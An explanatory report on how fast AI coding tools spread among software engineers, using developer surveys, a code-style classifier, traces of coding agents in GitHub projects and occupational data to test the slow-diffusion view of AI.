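# Why AI spread faster in software engineering than in most other work, and what that says about slow diffusion

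## What does the slow-diffusion view claim, and why is software a test of it?

The slow-diffusion view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will take decades to change the economy, because people, firms and laws adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Many economists and computer scientists hold some version of it. They point to electricity, computers and the internet, which took about that long to have their effects. Software engineering (designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs) looks like an exception, because AI tools that write code became routine there within a few years.

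The best-known statement of the slow-diffusion view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the forecast that the economy will change suddenly, within a year or two of AI passing some threshold of ability.

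### Four stages, four speeds

People discussing how fast AI is moving often conflate four processes that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use. A sufficiently disruptive technology may not spread far until firms change their structure and societies change their norms and laws.

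Narayanan presented the argument at a development economics conference in July 2025 (transcript in the World Bank's *ABCDE 2025*, 2025). He split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, for a total of four stages, and used coding as the running example. The table follows his slides for the talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example from coding | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
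|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (trials of how much a tool helps its users) | The gap between capability and reliability; the last stretch from demonstration to product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
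| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor put the least weight on the limit to methods. They argue that AI researchers do herd, and once neglected neural networks for decades, but their case for slow economic change is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) repeated the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after many readers took a disappointing model release as support for their view. They wrote that model releases, whether weak or groundbreaking, are not evidence for or against it. Only what happens in the later stages can test the view, so a profession with fast adoption matters much more to it than a record benchmark score.

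The main obstacle for applications is reliability. Narayanan told the World Bank audience that a voice assistant that plays the wrong song one time in ten is an annoyance, but nobody will buy a shopping assistant that sends one order in ten to the wrong address. Making an application reliable enough takes experience with real-world use, which comes slowly where errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took more than two decades because developers could extend the driving only as far as safety allowed.

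Early adoption is limited by how quickly people change their habits. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to adjust how they work and learn which mistakes to watch for. In the guide's words, "Deployment is not diffusion." Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

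Adaptation is the slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which draws on the history of electric factories. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's productivity benefits were still hard to see nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they had redesigned the whole building around the production line, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. Narayanan imagined an equally large change for software. If code becomes very cheap, selling the same program to millions of users may stop making sense for a company, and each firm might build its own. He put that "a few decades away".

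Proponents of the slow-diffusion view also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy as a whole. They add that powerful AI will make itself felt "on different timescales in different sectors", so one fast sector does not refute their view outright, though it may still count against it.

### Extent and intensity of use

How fast a tool is being adopted depends on whether one measures the extent of use, which is how many people use it at all, or the intensity, which is how much of their work they do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference with a widely reported survey, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request, in August 2024. The same survey implied that AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap to infrequent use.

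The numbers come from a survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The range is wide because respondents reported their use in broad categories. They said whether they had used AI at work on every workday of the previous week or only on some, and whether they used it on a typical day for under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer. For someone who answered "some days" and "15 minutes to an hour", the low estimate assumes 15 minutes on a single day, and the high estimate assumes 59 minutes on every workday but one.

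The 40% in their data includes people who used AI only at home; among employed people, 28% used it for work. The share of hours assisted by AI was low mostly because 76% of workers reported zero hours of use. If the other 24% worked an ordinary week, AI assisted between 2 and 15% of their time. That is still modest, but it fits a minority making some real use of AI more than a large group barely using it.

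The distinction also matters for comparisons with older technology. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer (PC), which had reached 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model. Most of that lead came from use outside work. Adoption at work was similar, with AI at 28% after two years and the PC at 25% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot is free or nearly so, and that counting users ignores how many hours they use the technology. They suggest that, by some measures, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did.

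Both measures have risen since. Later rounds of the survey, charted in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, show weekly use at work growing from 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of assisted work hours growing from 4.1 to 6.3% over roughly the same period. In a revised version of their paper, Bick and colleagues put that share at 1 to 5% in late 2024. The figures in the 2025 essay are therefore out of date and were probably somewhat low to begin with, but the gap they illustrate remains. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one out of six.

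### How software gets made, and where AI comes in

A program starts with a specification, a decision about what it should do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the fairly standard steps that follow for projects on GitHub, the platform where many programmers store and share code. Someone describes a task or a fault in an "issue", where the team discusses it. A developer takes the issue on and works in a separate branch of the code, so as not to disturb anyone else. The developer saves related changes together as a commit, which the team can later reverse. When the task is finished, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the changes for review. Colleagues read them, ask for corrections, and eventually merge them into the main version. Now and then the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version for users.

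Typing code is a smaller part of software engineering than an outsider might guess. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a 2019 review of earlier studies in which coding took from 9 to 61% of developers' time. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team will take responsibility for.

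AI first came into wide use in software engineering through coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used coding assistant. It worked as an autocomplete, proposing the next few lines as the developer wrote code or a comment in plain English, for the developer to accept or ignore. After ChatGPT came out that November, programmers also began to paste questions and code into chatbots, and by late 2023 some code editors had a chat window built in.

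Coding agents do more of the job themselves. With interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, the developer describes a task, and the agent finds and edits the relevant files, runs the program and its tests, and tries again if something fails. The developer watches and approves or rejects changes along the way. Autonomous agents can work without the developer watching. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer can assign it an issue, as they would a colleague, and it works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. The distinction between the two kinds has become less clear, because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they supervise.

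Each generation of AI coding tools helps with more of the steps between writing code and releasing it. In Demirer and colleagues' model, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. An interactive agent writes whole files and helps somewhat with commits and pull requests, while an autonomous agent produces the pull request itself. None of them takes over the release, and AI output has no value until a person reviews it, unless a stage is fully automated. The amount of code can therefore increase without producing much more finished software.

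"Adoption" is therefore ambiguous in software. A programmer who accepted a suggested line in 2023 and one who delegates an entire feature in 2026 can both truthfully say in a survey that they use AI to code.

### Fourteen months apart

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used software as an example of how benchmarks mislead. They wrote that AI clearly excelled at self-contained coding problems, while its impact on real software engineering was "hard to measure but appears to be modest". Three months later, at the World Bank, Narayanan said that software was ahead of most occupations but still only in early adoption. He said people could make small apps with AI, but attempts to edit the enormous code bases of large companies were going badly. He also mentioned a study in which software engineers believed that AI was saving them time when measurements showed it was slowing them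 down.

By June 2026, the two authors were describing software engineering as the profession where AI's capabilities were most advanced and where "adoption has been exceptionally rapid".

Strictly, the statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about impact and the later one is about adoption, and the point of the framework is to separate the two. The tools had also changed in between. Interactive agents were only months old when the essay came out, and GitHub's autonomous agent arrived the following month. The authors still hold the view. In the June 2026 essay, they argue that coding agents have not caused mass layoffs because people still have to spend time deciding what to build and answering for the result. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that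 improve their own design.

The 2025 argument gave a general reason for slow adoption, which is that people change their habits at a human pace however quickly the technology improves. Yet software engineers took up a new way of working very quickly, even though they too work in organisations with old systems, unwritten knowledge and settled routines. Either something about software removed this limit on adoption, or the limit was never as strong as the argument supposed.

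Narayanan and Kapoor note that software engineering has "very few regulatory barriers" and infer that most other professions have even more protection against sudden job losses. That inference is reasonable if regulation is a large part of what sets software apart. But programmers can also test much of their output automatically, they are unusually skilled with computers, and vendors and employers have pushed them to use AI tools. Some of those conditions could spread to other work and some probably could not, so the forecast for accountants or lawyers depends on which of them contributed most to software's fast adoption of AI.

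## How fast have AI coding tools spread, and how is that measured?

By 2024, two years after GitHub Copilot's launch, most programmers used AI tools. Few people had used a coding agent before 2025, but by April 2026 more than a third of respondents to one survey used AI agents at work every day. Researchers have measured the spread by surveying developers, by looking for AI's style in published code, and by searching projects for traces that agents leave. Some companies have announced how much of their code AI writes. The results range from under a quarter to 90%, largely because some are shares of people, others of code, and others of projects.

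### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, first asked about AI tools in its annual survey in 2023, when 44% of respondents used them. The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reported that 90% of software professionals used AI, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how software teams work. The gap may come partly from who answered, since anyone can fill in Stack Overflow's survey, including people who do not program for a living.

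Both figures measure only how widely the tools are used, which by late 2025 had little room left to rise. In a talk on the DORA report, published by IT Revolution, the speaker said DORA would not ask whether people use AI the following year, because it was like asking whether they use a computer at work.

Stack Overflow changed its survey question about AI use in 2026, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Respondents had previously said whether they used AI tools in their "development process", but in 2026 they ticked the kinds of AI tool or agent they used in their role at work. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counted people who create code as a primary part of their job. Any difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures therefore reflects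 the new wording and the new group of people as well as real changes in adoption.

How often developers use AI is now more informative than whether they use it, but published figures for daily use can leave out developers who don't use the tools. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. If 90% of developers used these tools, daily users would be 66% of all developers, and if 70% did, they would be 51%. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed over 1,100 developers and found that 72% of those who had tried AI coding tools used them every day.

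The same problem affects the figures for hours of use. The survey's website, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), reports that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. The accompanying chart shows 26% using it for one to two hours, 24% for two to four, and 31% for four or more. Those add up to 81%, and the text with the chart describes the last group as a share of daily users. The 80% is therefore probably also a share of daily users, which would make the share of all developers lower.

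In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 66% of AI users used coding agents, slightly more than the 63% who used chatbots. In its *Agents on a leash* (2026), a shorter survey from April, 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 annual survey. The figure for developers was 40%. The question covered agents for any kind of work, so some of these daily users may not have been using them to code.

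Developers also mostly used AI for certain parts of the job. Among those who developed with it in 2026, 67% used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it to look for faults. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on.

Stack Overflow recruits its survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions now that AI could answer them, and the heaviest AI users may have stopped visiting altogether. On the other hand, only 14,428 of the 30,903 respondents answered the question on their attitude to AI, and those who got that far may have been more interested in the subject.

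The State of Web Dev AI survey, which 7,258 web developers completed in 2026, asked how much of their code AI generates. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) gives the average answer as roughly 28% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reproduces the organisers' warning that a survey about AI probably attracts enthusiasts. Enthusiasts may have inflated both numbers, but they could account for the doubling only if the second year's respondents were much keener than the first year's, or if people had become more inclined to exaggerate.

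### AI-written code, detected from its style

People asked to estimate their own use may not know how much of their code came from AI, and some may play it down to avoid being judged. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, looked at the code instead. They gathered over 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and 2024 to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. All the projects used the programming language Python. Of the developers, 100,097 were in the United States. The rest were random samples of 2,000 developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

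They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell whether a person or an AI had written a given function (a self-contained block of code that does one job). Training required functions already known to be written by a person or by an AI. For human code, they used functions from 2018, before capable AI models were available. Because programming styles change, they added some from collections dated 2022 and 2024.

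To get AI-written examples for training the classifier, the researchers had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Every human example therefore had an AI counterpart that did roughly the same job. Without that matching, the classifier might have learned only which kinds of task people use AI for. Having a second model work from the description kept the new function from resembling the original too closely.

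The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a language model trained on code. It converts a function into a list of numbers that reflect its wording, its comments and how data moves between its variables. It then uses those numbers to estimate the probability that AI wrote the function.

The classifier scored 0.96 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve, when tested on functions it had not seen in training. This means that, given one AI-written and one human-written function picked at random, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

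That is a good score, but a classifier that sometimes mistakes human code for AI code will find "AI" even where there is none. In an earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, set out how they corrected for this:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of human-written functions that the classifier wrongly flags as AI, and the true positive rate is the share of AI-written functions that it correctly flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 90% of AI functions, 10% of human ones, and 33.2% of all functions in some country. The corrected share is (33.2 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 29%. This correction assumes that the error rates are the same in real projects as in the test data. If the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of human functions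 in real projects, the true share would be about 24%. Reassuringly, the method gives roughly 0% for the US in 2020, when almost no functions should have been AI-written.

Daniotti et al. estimate that AI wrote 29% of new or heavily revised Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. The share climbed steeply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and the generation of models that included GPT-4. Germany and France were at 23 to 24%, and India, which started late, was at 20%. China and Russia were further behind. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different sample, put China at 11.7%, Russia at 15.4% and the US at 30.1%. The Chinese figure is the least certain. American AI companies block access from China, which would lower use there, but many Chinese programmers share their code on Gitee, a platform the study did not cover.

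In the US, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. Only experienced developers measurably increased their output, though. Daniotti et al. found no difference between men and women.

The estimate leaves out a good deal of AI use. It covers only public code in one programming language. In the earlier version, Daniotti and colleagues kept only functions in which a commit had changed over 80% of the lines, which excludes small corrections. It also misses cases where a developer asks a chatbot to explain an error and then fixes it by hand.

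The main limitation of the 29% figure is its date. The paper came out in January 2026 and its abstract presents the figure as current, but the data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the figure describes the period of autocomplete and chatbots. Researchers could repeat the study on more recent code, because the classifier also recognised code from newer models, though somewhat less accurately. For now, the web developers' own estimates are the closest available update. Their 28% for 2025 is close to the classifier's result, even though the two studies covered different people and different kinds of code, which makes their 56% for 2026 a little more credible.

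### The marks that agents leave

Unlike autocomplete, agents often leave a record in a finished project. Many projects keep a file of instructions for them, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that explains how the code is organised and how to run its tests. Some agents also sign their commits as co-authors or give their branches recognisable names. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 tools and searched for them in 128,018 GitHub projects. Each project had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), and had been active in the three months before they drew the sample.

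They checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that their search had flagged. About 1% or fewer were clearly wrong, and about 3% were borderline. So when the search finds a coding agent, one was almost certainly used, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no agent was used.

As of February 21, 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or had told GitHub to ignore such files, which also indicates that the files exist. Another 12,951 had no files but did have commits by agents. Together, these projects make up 22.20% of the sample, which is the low estimate. For the high estimate, Robbes and colleagues noted that agent commits were visible in only 61% of the projects with files. If commits also reveal only 61% of agent users among projects without files, the 12,951 represent about 21,220 projects, which raises the total to 28.66%.

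They call this a very rough approximation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some projects with instruction files but no agent commits may belong to developers who tried an agent once and gave up, so there would be fewer hidden users than the calculation assumes. But there would be more if developers who keep instruction files out of a project are also especially likely to remove the agent's signature, as they may be.

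Developers can easily use an agent without leaving a trace. OpenAI's Codex does not sign its commits, and Claude Code lets users turn its signature off. Some developers check an agent's work and then commit it themselves, so it looks like their own. Others keep their instruction files in a separate place. The search also covered only work that reached the main version of a project, and it must have missed some tools. Robbes and colleagues think they more likely underestimated use than overestimated it.

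They also suspect that use is higher inside companies, where an employer may pay for the subscription. Their sample, drawn in August 2025, contains no projects that began after that. This probably lowers the result further, since 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth.

The number of projects with traces began to climb in late February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and rose fastest from mid-May, as several competitors appeared. Growth slowed from September to December but stayed faster than before May, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. In an earlier version of the study, Robbes and colleagues had seen hints that adoption was levelling off. They link the recovery to the more capable models that companies released at the end of 2025.

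These figures also measure extent. A project counts as an adopter if even one contributor uses an agent, which may partly explain why agent files were more common in projects with many contributors. Intensity was much lower. Among projects with visible agent commits and at least ten commits since adoption, agents had assisted a median of 6.7% of commits, and more than 18.6% in a quarter of those projects. Large projects were more likely than small ones to have agent files, but agents tended to account for less of their visible work. Unsigned commits lower all these shares, so the true shares are higher by an unknown amount.

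### Companies' figures for their own code

Companies know more about their own developers than any outsider, and some have announced what share of their code AI writes. Robbes and colleagues cite an early example from Meta, where the internal coding assistant, CodeCompose, had generated 8% of the company's code and developers accepted 22% of its suggestions. By the spring of 2025, the reported shares were larger. Daniotti et al. describe their 29% as "remarkably similar" to the shares claimed for Microsoft and Amazon, and take this as a sign that their result holds outside open-source Python. This is weak support because the company figures come from press reports. The earlier version of their paper cited a newspaper article for a claim about Google, and the final version cites the same article for a claim about Amazon.

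The percentage of code that a company says AI wrote is hard to interpret unless the company explains what it counted. It might count the characters that developers accepted from autocomplete, or every line in a commit that an agent helped with. It might also report AI's share of new code or of all its code. If a company has 100 million lines of code, none of it written by AI, and adds 10 million lines in a year, half of them written by AI, then AI has written 50% of the new code but under 5% of the total.

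Counting lines instead of commits also raises AI's measured share. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. If agents assisted one commit in ten, and every commit were the median length for its type, AI would account for 24% of the added lines. A count of lines written includes code that developers may delete a week later.

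The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. In one study of Copilot, developers spent 22% of their time evaluating its suggestions and only 14% writing new code. A company's claim that AI writes most of its code could be true even if its engineers spend their days specifying, reading and correcting that code.

Microsoft has a further reason to publicise high figures, since its subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. Its public projects do show more signs of agents than those of its rivals. By February 2026, 26% of Microsoft's 938 projects in the sample had agent files or instructions to ignore them, compared with 15% of Meta's, 13% of Amazon's and 10% of Google's. But these projects are open source, and most of the companies' code is private.

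### How 90%, 29% and a quarter can all be true

The three best-known results are that 90% of developers use AI, AI writes 29% of functions, and about a quarter of projects show traces of agents. A made-up example of 100 developers who each produce 100 functions in a year shows how these results fit together.

| Developers | Use of AI | AI-written functions per developer | AI-written functions in total |
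|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Occasional autocomplete | 10 | 400 |
| 30 | Autocomplete and chatbots on most days | 40 | 1,200 |
| 20 | Agents | 65 | 1,300 |

A survey would find that 90 of the 100 use AI. A perfect classifier would find 2,900 AI-written functions among the 10,000, or 29%.

Now suppose the developers work in 20 projects of five people each, and the 20 agent users are spread over eight of those projects. In three of the eight, the agent users have turned off the agent's signature and keep their instruction files private. A search for traces would find agents in five of the 20 projects, or 25%, when the real figure is 40%. It would also miss all 70 people who use only autocomplete and chatbots.

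The real measurements also come from different times. The 29% is for the end of 2024, the 90% for 2025 and the traces for February 2026, so they could differ even if they all counted the same thing.

The example also shows how two of the measures can miss deeper use. Suppose the same developers hand more of their work to AI the following year, and it writes 40, 70 and 95 functions per developer in the three groups of users. AI now writes 5,600 of the 10,000 functions, or 56%, the share that web developers reported in 2026. Yet 90% of the developers still report using AI in the survey, and agents still appear in a quarter of the projects searched.

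The slow-diffusion view holds that early adoption is slow mainly because people take time to change how they work. Trying a tool requires little change in how people work, so 90% adoption is weak evidence against this view. The increase in how heavily programmers use the tools is stronger evidence. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of code that web developers attributed to AI doubled, and the share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used agents every day rose from 14% to 37%. Both figures come from people who chose to answer a survey, but they suggest that many programmers changed their working habits within about a year.

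## How far ahead of other occupations is software?

Computing workers use AI more than most other people, but several occupations are close behind. In May 2026, 78% of Americans in computing jobs used generative AI for work, compared with 72% of managers. The lead is larger for heavy use and probably largest for coding agents, though the best data on agents come from the companies that sell them.

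Measuring how far ahead programmers are requires asking other workers the same question. Bick, Blandin and Deming survey US workers quarterly and break down the results by occupation, reporting adoption in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and hours of use in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how often employees in ten industries use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers firms instead of people, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives more recent figures from the same survey.

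| Source and date | Population | Question | Computing | Other groups | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Do you use generative AI for your job? | 78% (computing occupations) | Managers 72%; business and finance 60% | 45% |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | The same | On how many days last week, and for how long? (as a share of work hours) | 15% (computing occupations) | Science 10%; business and finance 8% | 6% |
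| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees aged 18 and over | How often do you use AI in your role? (share answering "daily") | 44% (technology industry) | Finance 29%; professional services 24% | 16% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, early May 2026 | US firms | Has the business used AI in any function in the past two weeks? | 40% (information sector) | Finance and insurance 34%; retail 14% | 20% |
| Lichtenberg, late 2026 | US business establishments | The same | Over 60% (computing and publishing) | Not given | 25% |

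### Using AI at all

The computing group in the first two rows is the "computer and mathematical occupations" category in US statistics. Besides programmers, it includes network administrators and security analysts, who may write little code.

When Bick and colleagues first asked, in August 2024, 54% of computing workers used AI for work, slightly below the 56% of managers who did. Computing has led in all seven rounds since, but its 6-point lead in May 2026 could be chance. The four latest rounds had nearly 14,000 employed respondents, or about 3,500 each. If 4% of them worked in computing, matching the group's share of US jobs, each computing figure rests on about 140 people and has a margin of error of about 7 points. The figures for other groups also fluctuate. Among people in business and financial operations, Bick and colleagues found that AI use fell from 48% to 31% in a single quarter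 and rose to 54% six months later, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in habits.

Software looks even less exceptional when occupations are defined more narrowly. Bick and colleagues pooled the four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 and ranked detailed occupations by the share of workers who use generative AI. Software developers came eighth, at 79%. Computer programmers, whom US statistics count separately, were at 81%. Between the two were public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and chief executives, all at about 80%. The top three were other computing occupations, led by computer and information research scientists at 87%. The exact order means little, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be ranked, but there is no clear gap between software and all other occupations.

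Rates of AI use form a continuum across occupations. Bick and colleagues sorted occupations into ten-point bands by their rate of use, weighting each occupation by its size. Every band from 10–20% up to 70–80% contains between 10 and 18% of occupations, and only about 1% lie above 80%. The lowest rates are mostly in jobs that involve physical work or care, such as animal caretaking (5%) and licensed practical nursing (10%). But receptionists are also near the bottom, at 8%, and clerical workers in general use AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks.

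Programming does not stand out as a task either. Among workers who design integrated computer systems, 60% use AI for that task, and among those who design websites or web applications, 55% do. The shares are similar for preparing research reports (61%) and developing marketing plans (55%). No task has more than 70% of its workers using AI for it. Occupations with high adoption tend to have several tasks for which many people use AI, so most workers use it for at least one.

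### Using it heavily

Computing's lead is larger in the share of work hours that AI assists than in the share of workers who use it. Computing workers are 1.7 times as likely as the average worker to use AI, but the share of their hours it assists is 2.4 times as large (15.1%, compared with the FRED Blog's figure of 6.3% for all workers). In Bick and colleagues' figures, the share of hours is 10.1% in life, physical and social science and 8.4% in business and financial operations.

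Even in computing, 15% is only six hours of a 40-hour week. But the survey counts the time people spend actively using AI. A developer who gives an agent an hour's work and turns to something else might report only the few minutes it took to write the instructions. If so, the survey understates how much work people delegate, especially in the occupations that use agents most.

Technology also leads in Gallup's figures for daily use. It is 15 points ahead of finance, which is further than finance is ahead of the average for all employees. The other seven industries, apart from professional services, range from 8 to 17%. Because these figures are by industry, technology includes salespeople and recruiters at software companies, and finance includes programmers at banks. Programmers themselves therefore probably lead by more than 15 points.

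The Census Bureau's figures are the least informative about software. Its information sector includes broadcasters, film studios and libraries, but excludes firms that write software to order, which count as professional services. The last row covers a narrower group of computing and publishing firms, including software publishers, so the difference between 40 and 60% doesn't necessarily mean that use grew. The Bureau also counts a firm as a user whether its programmers delegate most of their coding to agents or its marketing department has used a chatbot to write a slogan.

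AI use differs greatly by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of all firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, compared with 50 to 60% of very large firms in each of the information, professional services and finance sectors. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, the most common function. Strategy and business development came second, and IT came third at 41%.

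### Is the gap widening or closing?

The gap in AI use between computing workers and the average worker has widened since 2024, mostly between February and August 2025. In February, computing workers' rate of use was 22 percentage points above the 33% that Bick and colleagues found for all workers. By August the gap was 34 points, and it has since stayed between 28 and 32. Sampling error could explain a change in a single quarter, but probably not one that has lasted this long. The ratio of the two rates rose only slightly, from 1.6 in August 2024 to 1.7 in May 2026.

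Managers were 15 points behind computing in May 2025 and 6 points behind a year later. The gap with business and financial operations has also narrowed since early 2025, though unevenly.

Managers in May 2026 were six to nine months behind computing workers, roughly where computing had been in the second half of 2025. People in business and finance were about a year behind. Workers as a whole, at 45%, had not yet reached the 54% that computing had in August 2024. At the past year's pace of about 10 points, they would get there in the spring of 2027, more than two and a half years after computing. However, many of them do manual work, so the average may level off before then.

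Lags of one to three years are very short by the standards of the slow-diffusion view, but they only concern whether people use AI at all.

Measured by hours of use, other office workers seemed to be catching up with computing workers through most of 2025. The share of work hours assisted by AI barely grew in computing, from 9.2% in late 2024 to 9.7% a year later, while in business and finance it rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Then computing pulled further ahead, reaching 11.8% in February 2026 and 15.1% in May. The timing fits the rapid spread of coding agents at the start of 2026, but much of the increase in the lead comes from one round of a noisy survey.

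Gallup's polls also suggest that AI use in the technology sector has accelerated recently. TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* reported that nearly a third of technology workers used AI daily in late 2025 and that adoption might be stabilising. By August 2026, 44% used it daily. Among all employees, daily use rose from 10% in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 16% a year later. The gap therefore widened in percentage points, although daily use grew at least as fast proportionally among all employees.

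AI use has grown faster among scientists than in computing. AI assisted 3.1% of work hours in life, physical and social science in late 2024 and 10.1% in May 2026. The figure had been 12.7% in February, and its exact level is uncertain because the occupation is small. According to FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, AI use at work in professional, scientific and technical services also rose quickly, from 45% in August 2024 to about 62% in late 2025, although this industry includes many software firms.

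Firms in general have begun to adopt AI faster than they expected. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that adoption in the first half of 2025 matched what firms had forecast at the start of the year, but in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg, it was 2.3 points above their forecast of six months earlier. The levels in the two periods aren't directly comparable, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function.

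### How much of all AI use is coding?

Much of what people do with Anthropic's model Claude is coding. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) assigned 35% of conversations on Claude.ai to tasks that belong to computing occupations. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of Claude users. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, similar to computing's share of Claude usage.

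The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* explains that an occupation's share of AI use is informative only when compared with its share of the workforce. Computing workers hold 4% of US jobs, and they are more than seven times as common among Claude's surveyed users as in the workforce. Most of that lead probably comes from who Anthropic's customers are.

Bick and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of computing workers' share of all AI-assisted work time in the US. These workers hold 4% of jobs, and AI assists 15.1% of their hours, compared with 6.3% of everyone's. If they work average hours, their share is 4% × 15.1 ÷ 6.3, or about 10%, which is a third of their share among Claude's users. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Claude has users around the world and some of them use it outside work, but a threefold difference is hard to explain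 unless Claude's customers are unusual. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that US states with more computing professionals use Claude more.

The mix of users can also change between editions. By February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations as casual users signed up, many of them after an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl, according to PPC Land. New users who ask for recipes lower coding's share of conversations even if programmers use Claude for coding as much as before.

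At the same time, programmers were moving to Claude Code, which reaches the model through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), the connection that other software uses. Its traffic therefore does not count towards Claude.ai. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that coding already made up 44% of API traffic in 2025, compared with 36% of Claude.ai conversations. In the June 2026 edition, code and technical work made up only about a sixth of what Claude produced in chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. This figure counts types of output instead of types of task and leaves out Claude Code, so it does not show that coding had collapsed since February.

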